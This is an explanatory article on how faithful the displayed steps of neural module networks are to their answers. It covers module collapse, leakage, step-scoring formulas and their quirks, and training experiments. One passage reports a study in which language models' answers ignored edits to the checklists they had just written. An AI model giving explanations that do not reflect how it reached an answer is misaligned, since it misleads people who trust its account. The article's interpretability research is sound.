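# Measuring whether a modular question-answering model's displayed steps are faithful to its answer

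## How a modular question-answering model works and what "faithful" can mean

A neural module network (module network for short) is a question-answering model that turns each question into a small program and runs it. The program's operations are called modules. Most are small neural networks, each meant for one job, with names such as find, filter and count. For a question about a photograph, find might return the regions that contain dogs. The model can display what every module returned, so a person can read the steps in order as an account of how the model got its answer. That account may not be true, and researchers have proposed several ways to check it.

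*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design, and most work on it dates from 2016 to 2021. Some work continued later. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) trained modules to answer visual questions, using feedback to push each module toward its expected output. The problem of measuring faithfulness persists in language models that call tools.

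### The parser and the executor

A module network has a parser, which translates the question into a program, and an executor, which runs it. The 2015 parser used an off-the-shelf grammar tool and fixed rules to turn "what color is the truck" into color(truck). *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a neural network that learns to generate the program. Programs are nested, so the innermost module runs first and passes its output to the module around it.

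Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, use the sentence "All the dogs are black", which the model must judge true or false of some photographs. Its program is:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

In words: count the dogs, count the black dogs, and check that the two numbers are the same.

Before any module runs, an object detector proposes 36 rectangular boxes in each photograph. A large pretrained network called LXMERT then reads the sentence and the boxes together and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every word and every box. The find module receives the vector for "dogs" along with the box vectors, and returns one probability per box. These probabilities are independent of each other, so several boxes can be close to 1 at once. The filter module receives find's probabilities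 and the vector for "black", computes a fresh score for each box, and multiplies the two. In its simplest version count just adds up the probabilities. Here are some invented figures for a picture with one black dog and one brown one:

| Box | find[dogs] | Score for "black" | filter[black](find[dogs]) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Brown dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Patch of grass | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
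| Sum (count) | 1.90 | | 0.92 |

The counts are roughly two and one. The equal module treats each count as a probability distribution over whole numbers, centred on the sum, and adds up the probabilities that both are 0, both are 1, and so on. The result should be low with sums this far apart, and the model answers False.

The sentence comes from NLVR2, a dataset that Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*. Each of its 107,292 examples has a sentence, a pair of photographs from the web, and a label of true or false. A crowd worker looked at four pairs of similar photographs and wrote a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two. The same sentence therefore appears with both labels, so its wording alone doesn't reveal the label. Always answering True scores about 51%, while people score about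 96%.

For NLVR2, Subramanian and colleagues supplied gold programs instead of using a parser. Gold programs are derived from human annotation and count as the correct translation of each sentence. They generated these programs automatically from crowdworkers' breakdowns of the sentences, and a few came out needlessly complicated. So when the model's steps go wrong, a bad translation is usually not the cause.

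### The same idea on a page of football

The other main dataset is DROP (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019). It has 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, many of which summarize American football games. Answering a question usually requires counting, sorting or arithmetic, and about two thirds of the answers are numbers. Crowd workers could submit only questions that an existing reading-comprehension model had failed to answer.

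Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, built the modules for this kind of question. A passage has no boxes, so find returns a distribution over its words, meaning a weight for each word, with the weights summing to 1. Most other modules also receive and return such a distribution. The relocate module moves the weight from an event to something connected with it, such as from a field goal to the kicker's name. The count module estimates how many separate stretches of words carry weight. "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?" becomes relocate(find-max-num(filter(find))), and each module also receives the part of the question it needs.

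The least obvious of these is find-max-num, which picks out the event with the largest number attached. Suppose a passage reports touchdowns of 2, 3 and 75 yards and the program contains find-max-num(find[touchdown]). The find module should put about a third of its weight on each of the three mentions. The find-max-num module first shifts that weight from the mentions to their numbers, giving 2, 3 and 75 a third each. Taking a hard maximum at this point would block the training signal, which has to flow backwards through every step. So the module computes a soft one. It asks how likely each number is to be the largest in a sample of three draws from the distribution:

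P(N is the largest) = P(x ≤ N)³ − P(x ≤ the next number down)³

This gives 1 − (2/3)³, or about 0.70, for 75, about 0.26 for 3, and about 0.04 for 2. The module then maps these weights back to the words of the passage, which puts about 70% of the output on the 75-yard touchdown. If the question was how long the longest touchdown was, another module, find-num, then extracts the number.

### What training on answers alone does to the steps

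Labelling the correct output of every module for every question would be very expensive, so the usual method is end-task supervision, which trains the model on final answers only. Training adjusts all the modules together to make the right answer more probable, but the data doesn't mark which boxes or words find should return. The name "find" therefore describes what the designer hoped the module would do. Hu and colleagues named their modules according to their inputs, outputs and "potential functionality", but wrote that each module is "merely a function with parameters" whose behaviour they did not restrict during training.

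Instead, modules often collapse, meaning that one module does the work of two. For example, in count(filter[black](find[dogs])), if find returns only the black dogs, filter has nothing left to remove. The count is still right, so training on answers does not penalize the collapse.

The pull is stronger in the football case. Gupta and colleagues point out that for "how many yards was the shortest goal?" the model gets feedback only about the shortest goal, which biases the earlier modules toward returning that goal alone. Their formula suggests that training may actively reward this, because training favours whatever raises the probability of the right answer. If find spreads its weight evenly over the three touchdowns above, the correct one, at 75 yards, ends up with 0.70 of the weight. If find selects only that touchdown, it ends up with all of the weight.

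Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) report this behaviour in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*. In their ordinarily trained network, find[field goal] directly selected the longest or shortest field goal whenever the question asked for one of those. This hurt the network's answers to other questions, such as "How many field goals were scored?", which need the whole set.

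The find module can do this even though its input is only the phrase "field goal", without the word "longest", because of leakage, meaning information that reaches a module by a route the displayed steps do not show. Networks such as BERT and LXMERT compute each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the vector for "car" in "red car" may already contain information about "red". A find module that receives this vector can learn to find red cars. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021) gives a similar example. In a program for "red objects left of the cube", the module relate[left] may come to select things that are both to the left and red, which makes its name misleading.

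"All the dogs are black" is a stranger case, because training on answers should discourage collapse there. If find returned only black dogs, both counts would always match and the model would always answer True. Yet in the example Subramanian and colleagues print, the basic network correctly answers False even though find[dogs] misses one of the dogs and the output of filter is wrong too. In another of their examples, find returns meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, but count still correctly returns three. The count module in that version received the visual features of the boxes as well as find's probabilities, so it could do some of the finding itself. An NLVR2 answer also has only two possible values, so many wrong sets of steps will produce the right one.

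### Faithful is different from convincing

When a displayed step misleads like this, people call the explanation unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that many earlier papers had conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. One of the paper's examples is a model with an extra component that is trained on human-written justifications and writes one for each prediction. These justifications will probably sound good, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model made its prediction.

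They worry most about cases where someone acts on the explanation. For example, a judge might receive a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and take the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, because it encourages the judge to rely on a misleading account of how the model reached its prediction.

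A module network runs the program it displays, and the probabilities it shows are the ones that find passed to the next module. This makes it look safer than a separate justification-writer, but Jacovi and Goldberg advise against taking comfort from that. They regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other, and they cite attention weights, which researchers had treated as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on them. In a module network, the label "find[dogs]" may not correctly describe the probabilities shown under it, and numbers that aren't displayed may also have shaped the answer.

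Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. They observe that researchers commonly defined it strictly, found a counterexample, and declared the method unfaithful. They expect such a search to succeed nearly always, because an explanation simplifies what the model did and the lost information will cause a mismatch on some input. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. This seems right for module networks, where the find module might work well for dogs and badly for safety pins. However, the proposal doesn't settle how much faithfulness is enough, and they leave the formal definition as an open problem for the field.

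Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use gold labels supplied by humans, because such labels record what people think the model should do, which moves the test back toward measuring plausibility. Yet in the same year, Subramanian and colleagues compared module outputs with human annotations. They named the result "module-wise faithfulness" and presented it as one example of the graded approach that Jacovi and Goldberg had called for.

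The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. A module's name specifies what it should do, so find[dogs] should return the dogs. Comparing its output with the dogs that annotators marked is a fair test of whether the module meets that specification, but a poor test of whether the answer came from that output. The word "faithful" has been used for both properties, and for a third.

### Correctness, agreement and dependence

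Step correctness is how closely a module's output matches its gold output, the result that human annotators judge to be right. Module-wise faithfulness measures this by scoring the overlap between the module's output and the annotated boxes or words.

Step-answer agreement is whether the displayed steps, followed as the program prescribes, lead to the model's answer. Checking this requires no annotations, but wrong steps can pass. Correct steps can also fail, for example if find and filter return exactly the right boxes for a picture of a black dog and a brown dog, and the program therefore implies False, but the model answers True. That can happen if the answer has a second source. The 2015 network combined the output of its modules with a prediction from a separate network that read only the question, partly so that it could make sensible guesses such as "brown" for the colour of a bear.

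Dependence is whether the answer changes as the program implies when someone changes a step's output. Testing it requires an intervention, which means replacing a module's output during a run and observing the answer. In the two-dog example, if the steps are correct and the answer is False, correctness and agreement both hold. Deleting the brown dog from find's output before the later modules run should bring both counts to one, so the program implies True. If count has been getting its number from the visual features, the model will still answer False. In that case, the steps matched the original answer without producing it, and nothing in the original display would have revealed that.

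*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for current language models that fill in a checklist or rubric before deciding. The models' answers often matched what they had just written, but often didn't change when the researchers edited it. The researchers write that a model could reach the same answer through a shortcut from the input that happens to agree with the checklist or rubric.

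An answer can depend on a step that is incorrect, as with the collapsed football module. Suppose find[touchdown] returns only the 75-yard touchdown, find-max-num passes it along, and the model answers 75. The steps agree with the answer. Replacing find's output with the 3-yard touchdown changes the answer to 3, so the answer also depends on the step. But the step is still incorrect, because find[touchdown] should return all three touchdowns, and someone reading the display would conclude that the game had only one.

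Which of these properties matters depends on why a person is looking at the steps. One reason is to find the source of an error, which Gupta and colleagues list as an advantage of their design. When an answer is wrong, a developer can see that find picked the wrong event or find-num the wrong number, and can train that module further. The developer needs step correctness to identify which module isn't doing its job. Dependence also matters, because repairing find won't help if the answer doesn't use find's output. Subramanian and colleagues note that collapse, where several reasoning steps merge into one module, makes it hard to tell which module caused a mistake.

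The other reason is to decide whether to trust an answer that nobody has checked independently. A person inspects the steps, finds them sensible, and so accepts the answer. This inference works only if the steps are correct, lead to the answer, and were actually used to produce it. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that unfaithful explanations may give people unjustified confidence in a model's output and hide the ways it fails. In the two-dog example, a user would see both animals correctly boxed and a matching answer, but could not tell that the count came from somewhere else.

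## How step scores are computed from human annotations

To measure step correctness, researchers need a record of each module's correct output and a formula for comparing it with the module's actual output. Subramanian and colleagues provided both in 2020, with one formula for photographs and another for text.

### What the annotators marked

For photographs, experts annotated 536 examples from NLVR2's development set, which models don't train on. In each gold program, they drew boxes around what each find, filter, relocate and with-relation module should return. A relocate module might move from a dog to its tongue. A with-relation module takes two sets of boxes and keeps those in the first set that have some relation to the second.

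Annotating one sentence can require a lot of drawing. In an example from Subramanian and colleagues, the sentence describes the photograph on the right as showing a brown dog sticking out its tongue. The gold program finds the dogs and keeps the brown ones. A second branch repeats both steps, moves from the brown dogs to their tongues, and keeps the exposed ones. Finally, with-relation keeps the brown dogs that have an exposed tongue.

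This program has seven outputs to annotate: two from find, three from filter, and one each from relocate and with-relation. It is one of the needlessly complicated gold programs. The second input to with-relation would have been enough on its own, so the with-relation score here is for an unnecessary step.

For text, the human annotations cover 215 questions from DROP's development set. Each question has a gold program and, for each module, the passage spans (stretches of consecutive words) that the module should return.

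The researchers score a text network using the gold program so that parser errors don't lower the modules' scores. In ordinary use, the network's parser generates the program, and the user sees the steps of that program instead. Subramanian and colleagues tried one version with an extra module, extract-answer, which takes the answer directly from the passage without intermediate steps. The parser can generate a program that uses this module and skips find and filter. The gold program still runs find and filter, so the network is scored on steps it might not have taken in ordinary use.

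### Scoring boxes in a photograph

A module can only assign probabilities to the boxes that the object detector proposed, while the annotators drew theirs freely, so the two sets rarely coincide. Scoring therefore starts by determining which proposed boxes are close enough to which annotated ones to count as matches.

The usual measure for this is intersection-over-union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Subramanian and colleagues treat two boxes as aligned if their IoU is above 0.5. That is stricter than it sounds, because two boxes of the same size fail if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. They share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds, so their IoU is exactly 0.5.

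Under a second threshold, a module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. The score then combines two fractions.

- Precision = selected boxes that align with some annotated box ÷ all selected boxes
- Recall = annotated boxes that align with some selected box ÷ all annotated boxes
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when a module selects things it shouldn't, and recall falls when it misses things it should select. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low.

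Suppose the annotators boxed three dogs and the find module selects four boxes. Two are on the first dog, one is on the second, and one is not on any dog. Three of the four selected boxes align with a dog, so precision is 3/4. Two of the three dogs have a selected box, so recall is 2/3. F1 is about 0.71.

Unusually, the two fractions have different numerators, three boxes in one and two dogs in the other. They differ because several proposed boxes can align with one annotated box, and one proposed box can align with several annotated boxes. If recall also used the three boxes, it would be 3/3, and the score would not reflect the missed dog. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of five proposed boxes around a single annotated object, where recall would be 5. If precision used the two dogs, it would drop to 2/4, penalizing the module for putting a second good box on the first dog. The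 researchers also considered counting how many of the aligned proposals a module selects, but saw no clear reason to prefer a module that picks all five boxes to one that picks the best of them.

Each example gets its own precision, recall and F1. The boxes from every find module in the program are pooled to give one set of scores for find, and the other three kinds of module are scored the same way. An overall score for the example pools the boxes from all four kinds. Each published score is an average over examples. Because the published F1 is an average of F1 values, it can differ from the harmonic mean of the published precision and recall, sometimes by a lot. One network's precision and recall both averaged 0.39, but its F1 averaged 0.11.

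### Testing the image score

A module that made no mistakes could still score below 1, because it can choose only from the boxes the detector proposes. If none of them fits the dog's tongue, relocate cannot return it. Subramanian and colleagues therefore computed the best overall scores possible with those boxes, which were 1 for precision, 0.84 for recall and 0.89 for F1. The maximum F1 for each module was 0.95 for with-relation, 0.92 for filter, 0.89 for find and 0.75 for relocate. Their best network had an overall F1 of 0.47, a little over half the maximum.

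They also recomputed the scores in other ways. The table gives overall F1 for the best network and for the worst, whose count module also receives the boxes' visual features.

| How the score is computed | Upper bound | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples (the main method) | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| All boxes in the dataset pooled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Average over single module outputs | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
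| Average over examples, laxer overlap rule | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

The choice of scoring method doesn't change which network ranks best or worst, but it changes the scores a great deal. A network whose steps are reported as "47% faithful" could have scored 38% or 62% on the same outputs.

Pooling the boxes gives more weight to crowded pictures. The main method counts an example with one large dog as much as an example with a dozen small birds, but the pooled score counts each bird as much as the dog. Pooling lowers the upper bound for recall from 0.84 to 0.63, which means that the detector produced no adequate box for more than a third of the boxes that the annotators drew.

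Averaging over single outputs means scoring each module separately each time it runs on a photograph. This narrows the gap between the two networks from 0.36 under the main method to 0.16, likely because of how empty outputs are treated. Precision is 0/0 when a module selects nothing, and recall is 0/0 when there was nothing to find. Both must happen often, since each example has two photographs and the object to be found, such as a dog, may be in only one of them.

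The paper gives no rule for these cases, but its averages suggest that 0/0 counts as 1. Under single-output averaging, the worst network has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.39. Without a special rule, an output can't have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0, because one aligned pair of boxes is enough to lift both above zero. It is then hard for F1 to fall so far below the other two. Counting 0/0 as 1 makes it easy. For example, the following invented mix reproduces all three averages:

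| Share of outputs | What the module did | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | Returned the right boxes, or rightly returned none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 28% | Selected nothing when there was something to find | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | Selected something when there was nothing to find | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8% | Selected only wrong boxes and missed the right ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real mix is surely messier. But when all this network's boxes are pooled, only about 7% of those it selected align with anything, so much of its 0.39 probably comes from photographs where the correct output was no boxes. A module that rarely selects anything will also get credit for those photographs, however badly it recognizes dogs.

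The choice of average can reverse the ranking of two networks on a single module. On the relocate module, the network that is worst overall scores 0.27 under the main method, while the best overall scores 0.21. When the boxes are pooled, the worst network scores 0.05 and the best scores 0.11.

The overall difference between these two networks is better supported. Subramanian and colleagues tested it with 100,000 random shuffles. In each shuffle, they swapped the two networks' F1 scores on each example with a probability of one half, then recomputed the difference between the averages. Fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced a difference as large as the real one, and this held for all three ways of averaging. The test makes it unlikely that the gap is an accident of which examples they annotated, but it can't correct for flaws in the score itself.

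The laxer overlap rule reduces the penalty for near misses. If the find module selects a box around a dog's head and shoulders, the IoU with the whole dog may be 0.4. Under the main rule, the module is penalized twice, because the box counts as a false selection and the dog counts as missed. Under the laxer rule, a selected box counts against precision only if it overlaps no annotated box. Recall is calculated the same way under both rules. The best network's precision rises from 0.42 to 0.71, so half of its lost precision came from boxes that partly overlapped an annotated box. A weakness of the laxer rule is that it doesn't penalize a box around most of the photograph, since such a box overlaps nearly everything.

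Rare objects get the lowest scores. The best network's find module averaged 0.71 on dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.29 on barbells, 0.22 on rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 on safety pins. The score for safety pins is probably low because the model doesn't recognize them. Subramanian and colleagues also report low scores for water, grass and ground because annotators can't easily put a box around them, so those scores may be weak evidence about the model.

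IoU also penalizes the same positional error more heavily when boxes are small. If a proposed box sits five pixels to the side of an annotated one of the same size, the IoU is 0.90 when the boxes are 100 pixels wide and 0.41 when they are 12 pixels wide, so an error that is harmless for the larger box counts as a complete miss for the smaller one. The gold boxes for find and filter cover 19% of the image on average, while those for relocate, which is often used to locate things like tongues and spots, cover 7%. This is probably part of why relocate has both the lowest upper bound and the lowest scores.

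### Scoring words in a passage

Text modules need a different formula, because their output is a set of weights over the words of the passage, and the weights sum to 1. For each gold span, the scorer adds up the weights on the words inside it. Call this total the span's mass. The score, which Subramanian and colleagues write as I, is the sum of the negative logarithms of these masses:

I = −Σ log(mass on gold span i)

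Lower scores are better. A span with a mass of 1 adds nothing to the sum, and each halving of the mass adds 0.69 (using natural logarithms). The score doesn't depend on how the weight is distributed inside a span. Gupta and colleagues used a similar expression in 2019 to train find-num on the assumption that an event's number usually appears within ten words of it. That expression also ignored how the weight was distributed within the window. This seems sensible for scoring, since it hardly matters whether find puts its weight on "touchdown" or on "3-yard touchdown run".

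Suppose a passage mentions two touchdowns and find[touchdown] should return both:

| Mass on first touchdown | Mass on second touchdown | I | Amount above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.93 | 2.55 |

The last row shows a collapse, in which find selects only the touchdown that the question is ultimately about. In the middle row, find puts a quarter of its weight on irrelevant words but still scores much better than the collapsed module, which puts none there. The formula penalizes omissions heavily and irrelevant words fairly lightly, which suits a test for collapse.

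The first row is as good as an output can be, and it doesn't score zero. This is a consequence of the formula that Subramanian and colleagues don't discuss. The masses on N separate spans can sum to at most 1, so their arithmetic mean is at most 1/N. Their geometric mean can't exceed their arithmetic mean, so the product of the masses is at most (1/N) multiplied by itself N times. The score I is the negative logarithm of that product. Therefore:

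I ≥ N log N

The minimum occurs only when each of the N spans has 1/N of the weight. It is 0 for one span, 1.39 for two, 3.30 for three and 8.05 for five.

Raw scores are therefore not comparable between questions with different numbers of gold spans. A find module that performs perfectly on a passage with three touchdowns scores 3.30. On a passage with a single touchdown, a module that puts only 10% of its weight on that touchdown scores 2.30, which looks better because it is lower. Dividing by the number of gold spans, N, would only reduce the minimum score from N log N to log N. Subtracting N log N from each question's score would make the minimum zero and give the values in the table's last column.

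The same problem arises when comparing different kinds of modules. In one of the 2020 text networks, find scored 13.7, while find-max-num and find-min-num averaged 2.2. A module that picks the longest touchdown normally has one correct span and a minimum score of zero, whereas find often has several correct spans and a minimum well above zero. The gap in scores therefore doesn't mean that find was six times worse.

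Comparing two networks on the same 215 questions is safer because the minimum is the same for both and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Percentage reductions are still misleading. Overall scores in the 2020 paper ranged from 11.2 down to 6.5, a 42% reduction. But if the average minimum on these questions were 4, the avoidable part would have fallen from 7.2 to 2.5, a 65% reduction. Subramanian and colleagues published an upper bound for photographs but no equivalent for text, so readers can't tell how close 6.5 is to perfect.

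The formula also has no maximum. A span with a millionth of the weight adds 13.8, so a few badly missed spans can dominate an average. This helps explain the high scores that Gupta and colleagues reported in 2021, when they reused the DROP annotations in their work on paired examples. With ordinary training, their network scored 46.3 overall and 110.4 in a separate experiment restricted to questions about the largest, the smallest or the number of something. A question with five gold spans would score 110 if each span held about three ten-billionths of the weight. Scores that high mostly reflect how close to zero the weights are, which matters little once a span has been missed.

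The two papers may also have computed the overall score differently. Each 2020 overall score lies between the scores for the separate kinds of module, as an average would. The 46.3 from 2021 is unlikely to be an average, because it is higher than the score listed for any kind of module, the highest of which is 30.6. Gupta and colleagues probably added up the scores of the modules in each question. Either way, the 46.3 in one paper and the 11.2 in the other are not on the same scale.

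### Mistakes that belong to another module

Both formulas produce a score for each kind of module, but a low filter score may not mean the filter module is at fault. Although Subramanian and colleagues supply the gold program, each module still runs on whatever the previous module returned, so the error may have started in an earlier module.

With photographs, the filter module multiplies its own score for each box by the probability it received from find. Suppose there are two black dogs, find gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.40, and filter correctly scores both 0.95 for "black". Filter's outputs are then 0.90 and 0.38. The second is below the 0.5 threshold, so filter's recall is 1/2 even though both of its colour scores were correct. No colour score could have prevented this, because scores can't exceed 1 and so the second output can't exceed 0.40. The relocate and with-relation modules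 inherit errors in a similar way. Each multiplies by the highest probability in one of its inputs, so if find gives the dog a low probability, every candidate box for the dog's tongue gets a lower probability too.

Text modules can recover a little when find gives the correct event too little weight, because filter multiplies the incoming weights by a mask and then rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the question is about the second quarter, and find puts 0.98 on a first-quarter touchdown and 0.02 on a second-quarter one. If the mask is 0.001 for the first and 0.9 for the second, filter puts about 95% of the weight on the correct touchdown. But if find gave that touchdown practically no weight, there is almost nothing for the rescaling to increase.

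An error in an earlier module can raise a later module's score as well as lower it. In filter[black](find[dogs]), for example, find may have collapsed so that it returns only the black dogs. If filter then passes its input through unchanged, its output matches the gold boxes exactly and it scores 1 without filtering anything. The collapse lowers find's score, because find has missed the other dogs, but filter appears to work correctly.

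Fixing an error in the find module can make find-max-num's score worse. When find correctly spreads its weight evenly over three touchdowns, the soft maximum puts only about 0.70 on the longest, so find-max-num scores 0.35 even if everything else works perfectly. If find instead wrongly puts all its weight on the longest touchdown, find-max-num can get the better score of 0.

Running each module on the gold output of the module before it would separate a module's own errors from those it inherits. In the first example, filter would receive both black dogs at full probability and get a perfect score. The published scores instead measure whether the output displayed at a given step is correct. A person reading the steps needs to know this, but a developer looking for the faulty module should start with the innermost one and work outwards.

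### Neither formula contains the answer

Both calculations use only the gold boxes or spans and the module's output. They don't use the model's final answer, so changing every True to False while leaving the module outputs alone would not change the scores.

A step can get a perfect score even when the model's answer is wrong. Suppose a photograph shows three dogs, and find gives one well-placed box on each dog a probability of 0.6 and every other box a probability of 0. All three boxes pass the threshold, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1. The simplest count module adds up the probabilities and gets 1.8, so the model will probably answer incorrectly when asked whether there are three dogs. Or suppose find puts two good boxes on each dog, all with probabilities near 1. F1 is again 1, since duplicates don't lower it, but the count is about six. Boxes too improbable to be selected can also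 affect the count. Subramanian and colleagues point out that twenty such boxes at 5% each add up to one object. They tested another count module that learns to disregard overlapping and improbable boxes, partly to avoid such errors.

In these cases the answer at least comes from find's output, but it may not when count also receives the visual features of the boxes. The annotators marked gold outputs for find, filter, relocate and with-relation but not for count, so this scoring leaves out the module that could be bypassing the displayed steps. If find returned perfect boxes and count didn't use them, the network would still get a perfect score.

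A step can also score low even though it faithfully shows how the model reached its answer. Suppose find[safety pin] selects a paper clip, the count module counts it, and the model answers that there is one safety pin. The find step gets an F1 of 0 because it selected the wrong object, but the display accurately shows that the model gave this answer because it counted a paper clip as a safety pin.

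Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), who surveyed more than 110 methods for explaining language-processing models, define faithfulness much as Jacovi and Goldberg do. By that definition, the paper-clip explanation could be faithful, but the perfect boxes that the count module did not use would not be. Module-wise faithfulness ranks those boxes above the paper-clip explanation.

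## What the scores found when training and design were varied

Step scores leave out the answer, so researchers can change a network and measure the effects on its steps and its answers separately. Subramanian and colleagues trained six versions of their photograph network and tested them on 5,772 examples. The table gives each version's answer accuracy and step F1. The last column uses the alternative method that scores every module output separately.

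| Version | Answer accuracy | Step F1 | Step F1, find only | Step F1, single outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Graph-count, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Graph-count, pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Graph-count, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

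LXMERT without any modules reached 71.7% accuracy on the same data. The modular version with Layer-count was almost as accurate, but the steps it displayed were mostly wrong.

### Three ways to count boxes

The first three versions differ only in their count module. This difference matters a lot on NLVR2 because every program contains count. Even the program for "there is a dog" uses it, since the exist module counts the dogs and checks that the total is at least one. The find and filter modules can therefore learn from the answers only through count.

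Layer-count is the most flexible design. It multiplies each box's visual features by the box's probability, sums the results into one vector, and passes this through two small neural layers to get a number. The vector still contains information about what is in the boxes, so the layers can learn to recognize dogs on their own. If they do, training does little to correct the find module.

A normalization step between the two layers probably makes this worse, because it rescales its input to a standard spread. If `find` doubled all its probabilities, the summed vector would also double, and the rescaling would largely undo the change. The total probability from `find` should determine the count, but may therefore have little effect on it.

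Sum-count adds up the boxes' probabilities and has no learned parameters. Raising any box's probability by 0.1 raises the count by 0.1, so the network can correct a wrong count only by changing the output of find or filter. Step F1 rose from 0.11 to 0.28, but accuracy fell by 2.8 points, probably in part because addition counts an object twice when two boxes cover it.

Graph-count, which Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett designed in 2018, addresses the double counting. It treats the boxes as nodes in a graph and learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore improbable ones. It has fewer than 300 parameters and doesn't receive the visual features. It recovered 1.2 points of accuracy, while step F1 stayed at 0.28. So the steps improved because the count module no longer received the visual features, and the more careful counting helped only the answers.

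When each output is scored separately, Sum-count gets 0.48, ahead of every version except the last. Under the main method, it has the highest precision of the six (0.49) and the lowest recall (0.31), which suggests that it selects few boxes, perhaps because every stray probability adds to its count. Selecting few boxes helps under single-output scoring, which seems to give full credit for correctly returning nothing. The evidence that Layer-count has the worst steps and the final version the best is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the versions in between.

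### Hiding words and borrowing labels

Cutting the count module off from the picture doesn't stop information leaking in from the rest of the sentence. Subramanian and colleagues therefore blanked out all the words a module wasn't supposed to use, so LXMERT computed the module's input from the remaining words alone.

In one example, the sentence was "the llamas in both images are eating". When find[llamas] had access to the full sentence, it selected no llamas. The researchers suspect that it was selecting only llamas that were eating, and there were none in the pictures. When the other words were hidden, it selected the llamas correctly.

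The averages fit this explanation. Recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51 while precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29, as expected if the find module had stopped narrowing its search to match the rest of the sentence. But the relocate module's score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, and accuracy dropped to 67.3%, the lowest of the six, so some of the context was evidently useful for answering.

The other change was to train find and filter on labelled boxes before training on NLVR2. The labels came from GQA, another dataset of questions about photographs, so nobody had to annotate NLVR2's training pictures. The researchers used simple GQA questions such as "Are there any red cars?", whose programs need only find and filter. They labelled a proposed box positive if its overlap with a correct box (IoU) was above 0.75 and negative if below 0.25. The extra training objective rewarded high probabilities for positive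 boxes and low ones for negative boxes, and ignored the rest.

This pretraining raised step F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 with no change in accuracy. The with-relation module improved from 0.37 to 0.42 and the relocate module from 0.19 to 0.21, even though neither had received labels. Both take boxes from earlier modules, so they probably benefited from better input.

Hiding words and pretraining together added 0.19, more than the sum of their separate gains of 0.05 and 0.08. This may be because hiding words makes the find module search for the whole category, while the pretraining labels teach it what members of that category look like. Compared with hiding words alone, the combination raised precision from 0.29 to 0.42 and recall from 0.51 to 0.66.

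The final version was 2.5 points less accurate than Layer-count. With 5,772 test examples, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points from chance alone, so this loss is probably real, but the 0.9-point difference between plain Graph-count and the final version could easily be noise.

### Supervising some of the text modules

For DROP, the researchers varied the training labels and the available modules. DROP answers get an F1 score based on how many words they share with the reference answer. Step scores are negative logarithms, so lower is better.

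| Version | Answer F1 | Step score | Step score, find only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program labels, with extract-answer | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| No program labels, without extract-answer | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Program labels | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 |
| Program labels, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| Program labels, plus number and date labels | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 |

"Program labels" are programs that the researchers obtained for 4,000 training questions using rules of thumb. The number and date labels also came from rules, which Gupta and colleagues devised in 2019 to guess what find-num and find-date should return. In that earlier work, rule-based labels for programs and module outputs covered only 5–10% of the training data.

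Adding the number and date labels improved the overall step score from 11.2 to 6.5 and left answer F1 about the same. The supervised modules improved from an average of 13.0 to 7.6, but the find module, which had no labels of its own, improved just as much, from 13.7 to 7.6.

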